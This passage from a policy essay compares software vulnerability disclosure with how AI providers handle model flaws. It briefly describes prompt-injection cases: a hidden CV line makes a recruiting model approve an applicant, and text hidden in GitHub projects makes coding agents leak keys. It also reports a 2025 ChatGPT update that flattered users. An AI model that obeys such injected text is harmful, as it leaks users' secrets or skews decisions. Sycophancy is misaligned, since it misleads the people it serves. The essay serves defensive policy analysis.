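Most free, openly licensed models with public weights are exempt from the first duty but not from the second. The exemption doesn't cover the most powerful models, which the Act treats as a "systemic risk". Providers of those models must also report serious incidents to the authorities, but the Act doesn't require them to send those reports to developers. The Act also doesn't set a minimum notice period for retiring a model.

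A voluntary code of practice, written by 13 independent experts, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signatories to its transparency chapter agree to publish contact details that developers can use to request documentation, and normally to answer those requests within 14 days. The code encourages but does not require them to make the same information public.

| Position in December 2025 | Companies in the transparency index |
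|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer |
| Signed part of it | xAI |
| Had not signed | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney |

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it did not take on the 14-day promise. Companies that have not signed must still obey the Act and have to show their compliance in some other way.

Providers have had to take these duties more seriously since August 2, 2026, when the European Commission was due to gain the power to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

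Companies that signed the code, including xAI, scored 11.2 points higher on the transparency index than the other companies. The code is unlikely to be the reason, because it came out in the middle of the scoring. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, also helped write the code, though he and his colleagues don't credit it with raising the scores.

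### What came before the law, and what came after

Dates help to separate what providers did by choice from what they did under legal pressure.

| Conduct | Legal position at the time |
|---|---|
| Signatories published evidence for about half of their White House commitments (2023–2024) | The commitments were voluntary |
| All 13 companies published change logs, and seven published a protocol for versions and retirements (2025) | The AI Act required neither |
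| Average transparency scores fell (2024–2025) | The new duties began during the scoring, but the index covered models chosen in May 2025, which have until 2027 |
| Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework (2025) | The code of practice had just listed it as a systemic risk |
| Five companies published fuller safety frameworks (by July 2026) | Deadlines in EU and US law were approaching |

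The last two rows are the best evidence so far that the law has changed what providers do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all expanded their frameworks as the deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical limits, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Meanwhile, four of the five had weakened the pause pledges they had made voluntarily.

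These frameworks mainly concern catastrophic risks, so they are little evidence of whether ordinary developers now get better documentation. Future editions of the index may not show this either, because a provider can meet its duty to developers by sending them documents privately. Researchers could find out by requesting the documentation from several providers as a small software company would, then recording how long each took to reply and what each left out.

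## Which lessons from software apply to AI models?

Most lessons from software security apply to the code, files and accounts around an AI model. They apply less well to the model's behaviour, because developers can't fix a bad answer by correcting a line of code. Unlike most software vendors, though, the provider of a hosted model can correct it for every user at once.

| Lesson from software | Condition that made it work | Hosted models | Downloadable models |
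|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines speed up fixes | Outsiders can find flaws and lawfully publish them, and makers can fix them one by one | Terms of use may forbid testing, and many faults have no full fix | Anyone can test a copy, but many faults have no full fix |
| Registry rules change what suppliers do | Suppliers need the registry, and a program can check compliance | Weak, because large providers also sell directly | Strong for file safety, weak for behaviour |
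| Component lists show who is affected | Parts have names and versions | True of code and parent models, rarely of training data | The same |
| Money and tools help willing makers | The makers lack time or money | Rarely true of large providers | True of many small developers |
| A fix protects only those who install it | Each user has to update | Does not apply, unless customers stay on an old version | Applies in full |

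### Deadlines need a fault that someone can fix

The closest thing to a deadline test on AI providers involves how chatbots send their answers. Many send the text a few letters at a time. Encryption hides the words, but anyone watching the network can see the size and timing of each piece. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a program trained to guess a conversation's topic from those patterns. The researchers told 28 providers about the problem in June 2025 and published in November.

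OpenAI and xAI had dealt with the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to act, and several never answered despite reminders. The share that acted is unclear because the study's 28 models came from only 11 providers, and four is 14 percent of 28 but 36 percent of 11. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba also had less to fix because they already sent text in larger batches, which can hide part of the pattern. Every provider faced a publication date, so the case can't show how much the date mattered.

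Each provider could address Whisper Leak on its own by adding random padding to the data it sent. Other faults come from how language models work. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model does so.

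Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into web forms. Programmers can prevent it by sending the form's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats it as one. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything it is given, including the recruiter's request and the CV. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. A disclosure deadline may therefore end with the publication of an attack that the provider can make harder but not impossible.

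Companies' reporting rules reflect this difference. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI companies and found 48 whose policies mentioned AI flaws. All nine policies that mentioned improper access to data accepted reports of it, but only 3 of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks and 1 of the 7 that mentioned hallucinations (facts the model invents) accepted reports of those. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that preventing them fully may be "completely infeasible". OpenAI (2026) also excludes jailbreaks from its public rewards for reporting safety flaws, and considers flaws outside its listed categories only if they come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

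Suppliers could use "we can't fix it" as an excuse. Piao and colleagues describe an opposing view, that leaking private data is a vulnerability whether the attacker used a database command or an English sentence. On that view, a deadline can still work if it applies to the product rather than the model. The recruiter's supplier can't stop the model from being fooled, but it can require a human check before the model approves anyone. OpenAI's programme partly follows this approach by accepting reports of prompt injections that make an AI agent leak a user's data at least half the time.

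### May outsiders publish what they find?

Project Zero could publish because it tested software on its own machines and needed nobody's permission. Someone testing a hosted model usually has an account and so has agreed to the provider's terms. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for legal protection for such research.

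Legal protection for researchers has improved since. In the study by Piao and colleagues, 67 percent of the policies that mention AI flaws include a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, compared with 18 percent of the others. HackerOne (2026), which runs reporting programmes for companies, has published a standard promise for AI testing, but adopting it is voluntary.

Outsiders also need to know whom to tell, because one fault can affect several providers' models. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems and found that recipients do not share reports with other groups by default. Their own tool can send one report to several organisations, including CERT/CC, which contacts the affected companies if the report warrants it (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across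 AI Platforms*). Shared faults also complicate deadlines, because if one provider announces its fix on day 20, attackers can try the same attack on the others.

### Which gates could set rules?

Maven Central's signing rule worked because most Java developers publish there and a program can check a signature. Hugging Face is in a similar position, with more than two million models. It posts warnings about unsafe files but still lets people download them. The flagged text classifier that appeared in 449 projects has had more than 655,000 downloads, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

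Hugging Face could refuse new uploads in the format that lets a file run hidden code, since a safer format exists. Leaving existing models alone would avoid breaking the products that use them. But a program can't check whether a model gives dangerous advice as reliably as it can check a file's format. It can only try a sample of questions, and a model that passes them all may still give dangerous advice on others.

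Cloud marketplaces, which sell access to other companies' models, could require notice periods and documentation in their contracts. They would have the most influence over small suppliers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sell directly and could leave. App stores would have less influence because they deal with the company that makes the app. A rule about the app's AI model would reach the model's provider only as a request from a customer, much as the US attestation form reached Stenberg.

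### What could a component list contain?

A hospital can search its SBOMs for a flawed component because the warning names the component and the affected versions. Model makers could similarly list their code libraries, the model they started from and any named datasets. This would help if someone discovered planted examples in one of those datasets.

Most training data is harder to list. A provider that trained on billions of web pages could publish every address, but the pages change, and a customer couldn't use the list to find which page caused a bad answer. Customers also wouldn't know what to look for, since nobody publishes warnings like "pages before version 1.3.4 are unsafe". For judging a model's behaviour, test results are probably more useful to a customer than a list of its training data.

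### When is lack of means an excuse?

Large AI providers have paid staff, so lack of time doesn't explain their failures as it does volunteers'. In late 2025 and early 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan showed that text hidden in GitHub projects could make AI agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub reveal passwords and keys. All three paid Guan ($100 from Anthropic, $500 from GitHub and an undisclosed sum from Google), but none published an advisory or a CVE entry, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Anthropic had rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10. Its customers could have been running an old version without knowing it was unsafe, and a warning would have taken little effort.

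Practice may be improving. After researchers presented other flaws in coding agents in August 2026, Anthropic released patches and assigned a CVE identifier, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*.

If nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection fully, even a rich provider that is required to fix it by a certain date will produce only a partial fix. Funding research may achieve more.

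Small developers who adapt a model and upload the result are closer to software volunteers. Like Python maintainers, whose tools now sign packages by default, they would probably benefit most from tools that save models in the safer format automatically.

### Fixing a model for everyone

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused ChatGPT's model to flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on April 28 (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Users didn't have to install anything or wait months for the fix, whereas Pixel owners waited months for Linux fixes.

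The same central control had delivered the faulty version to everyone. A company that stays on an older, dated version avoids unwanted changes but also misses fixes, so the patch gap returns.

Fixes may reach users of downloaded models more slowly than users of ordinary software. Linux distributions, which package free software for users, shipped fixes for a group of AI-found flaws in a median of one day, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). They could copy a small change, but a corrected model usually arrives as a complete replacement, and a company that has trained its old copy further has to repeat that training and testing.

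### The hopeful case and the doubtful case

The case for optimism is that AI has a few large providers with paying customers, and a provider can help all its customers with one central correction. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models part of this argument mathematically, with one provider and several competing customers. In this setup, accidents cost the customers money, so they will pay more for a safer AI model.

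Safety in Tsoy's model comes from extra training examples. If a customer collects *k* examples and the provider collects *n*, the customer's product is as safe as if it had

*k* + *n*^ρ

examples of its own. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples fit the customer's task less well. With ρ = 0.5, the provider's 10,000 examples are worth 100 of the customer's.

Suppose each customer wants the equivalent of 300 examples it collected itself, and the provider's data is worth 100 of them. The customer collects the other 200. If the provider raises its total to 40,000 examples, worth 200 to the customer, the customer collects only 100. Every customer saves money, but the product is no safer. Products become safer only once the provider has more than 90,000 examples and customers stop collecting their own.

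The provider keeps only part of what it saves its customers, because they bargain over the fee. With ρ = 0.5, a flat subscription fee and equal bargaining power, it collects a quarter of the examples that would maximise the industry's total profit, as long as customers still collect some themselves. Doubling the number of customers makes it collect four times as many. Customers would gain by jointly paying for more examples, but they don't reach that deal when each negotiates separately. This is a milder form of the free-rider problem in open-source fixes, because the provider gets paid.

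Tsoy finds that a moderate legal minimum for the provider would raise the industry's profit in this case, while a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes identical customers and perfect enforcement. A small company that can't collect 200 examples would have a less safe product.

The hopeful case has other support. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that published and verified safety measures strengthen companies' incentives, because everyone can see who falls short.

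The first reason to doubt that lessons from software apply to AI models is secrecy. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), each company in the chain keeps what it knows about risks to itself, most likely for commercial reasons. Rivalry makes this worse, since an outside evaluator who works for several providers might pass one's methods to another. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that some risks appear only when a customer connects the model to its own tools, so the provider can't warn of them. Better cooperation from providers would therefore not be enough.

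Customers who can't easily switch models have less influence. A company may have spent months adjusting its instructions and tests to one model, and the provider knows that. Customer pressure is therefore most likely to work on faults that customers can see and would leave over, and least likely to work on hidden faults, which customers don't know to complain about.

### A dangerous fault in a supplier's model

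Suppose a European pharmacy chain runs a chatbot built on a hosted model. Staff find in tests that when a parent gives a child's weight in pounds, the model reads it as kilograms in about 3 conversations out of 100 and suggests 2.2 times the right dose. The chain can switch off dose questions that day or have ordinary code calculate the dose, but other pharmacies that use the same model still have the fault.

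If the chain relies on goodwill, it emails the provider. The provider may correct the model within days, or it may classify the report as a hallucination, which most disclosure policies exclude, and never reply. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a broader category, "flaw", which covers any unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended design and would include the dose error. It also proposes a process for settling disputes.

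If the provider reports a fix, the chain has to repeat the test many times, because the fault appears only occasionally. If the fault were still there and affected 3 percent of answers, the chain would have about a 5 percent chance of getting 100 correct answers in a row (0.97^100) and about a 1 percent chance of getting 150.

The chain can set a **deadline** by announcing that it will publish in 90 days, which can get a provider's attention. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* is a security company's account of reporting a flaw in Cursor, an AI coding product. More than six months passed without a patch, and Cursor responded publicly in detail only after Mindgard had published. Cursor's defence was that the report fell outside its reward programme.

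A pharmacy has more to lose by publishing than a security company does, because its customers will read the news and the provider could close its account. But publishing this fault is less risky than publishing most software flaws, because attackers gain little from a confusion between pounds and kilograms, and other pharmacies could switch off dose questions at once. The chain therefore has good reason to warn others about accidental faults like this one long before day 90.

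A pharmacy chain's contract with its AI provider could require the provider to answer within two working days, warn every customer about confirmed dangerous faults and keep old versions available for six months. If the provider broke these terms, the chain would probably get money or the right to leave the contract, not a working model. A confidentiality clause could also stop the chain from warning other pharmacies. A single small pharmacy would have to accept the provider's standard terms. The EU's AI Office is supposed to recommend voluntary terms for such contracts but had not published any, according to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026).

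The EU's AI Act requires the provider to keep its documentation for developers up to date, so the provider arguably has to mention a known problem with units, but the Act sets no deadline for fixing it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the EU's revised product liability rules make manufacturers of defective software and components liable without proof of carelessness. This adds a financial reason to act. If a child were harmed, the family might have a claim against both the chain and the provider, but compensation would come only after the harm. If the chain had substantially modified a high-risk AI system, the AI Act would treat the chain as that system's provider, with the duties that follow.

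Only the contract term guarantees that other customers hear about the fault, and only if somebody negotiated it. A law could require the same warning, as the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to inform users about flaws that attackers are exploiting. Without such a law, the chain's own code for calculating doses protects its customers more than any of the four.

### What would prove the comparison wrong?

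An organisation that reports many separate, fixable flaws to AI providers could randomly assign each flaw either a 90-day deadline or a polite request. The Zero Day Initiative's deadline roughly halved the share of slow fixes in software. If both groups of AI flaws took equally long to fix, the lesson about deadlines would not apply to AI providers.

Researchers could also retest supposedly fixed model faults after three months, using reworded questions. If nearly all stayed fixed, model faults would be much more like software flaws than David C and many companies believe, and "we can't fix it" would be a poor reason for leaving them out of reporting programmes.

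Software maintainers often fix flaws silently. To see whether AI providers do the same, someone could count how often a provider that learns of a dangerous fault from one customer warns the others when no contract or law requires it. If most did, the software record would be too pessimistic a guide to how AI providers behave. Three companies paid Guan and published no advisory, which suggests that they don't, but three cases are too few to settle the question.
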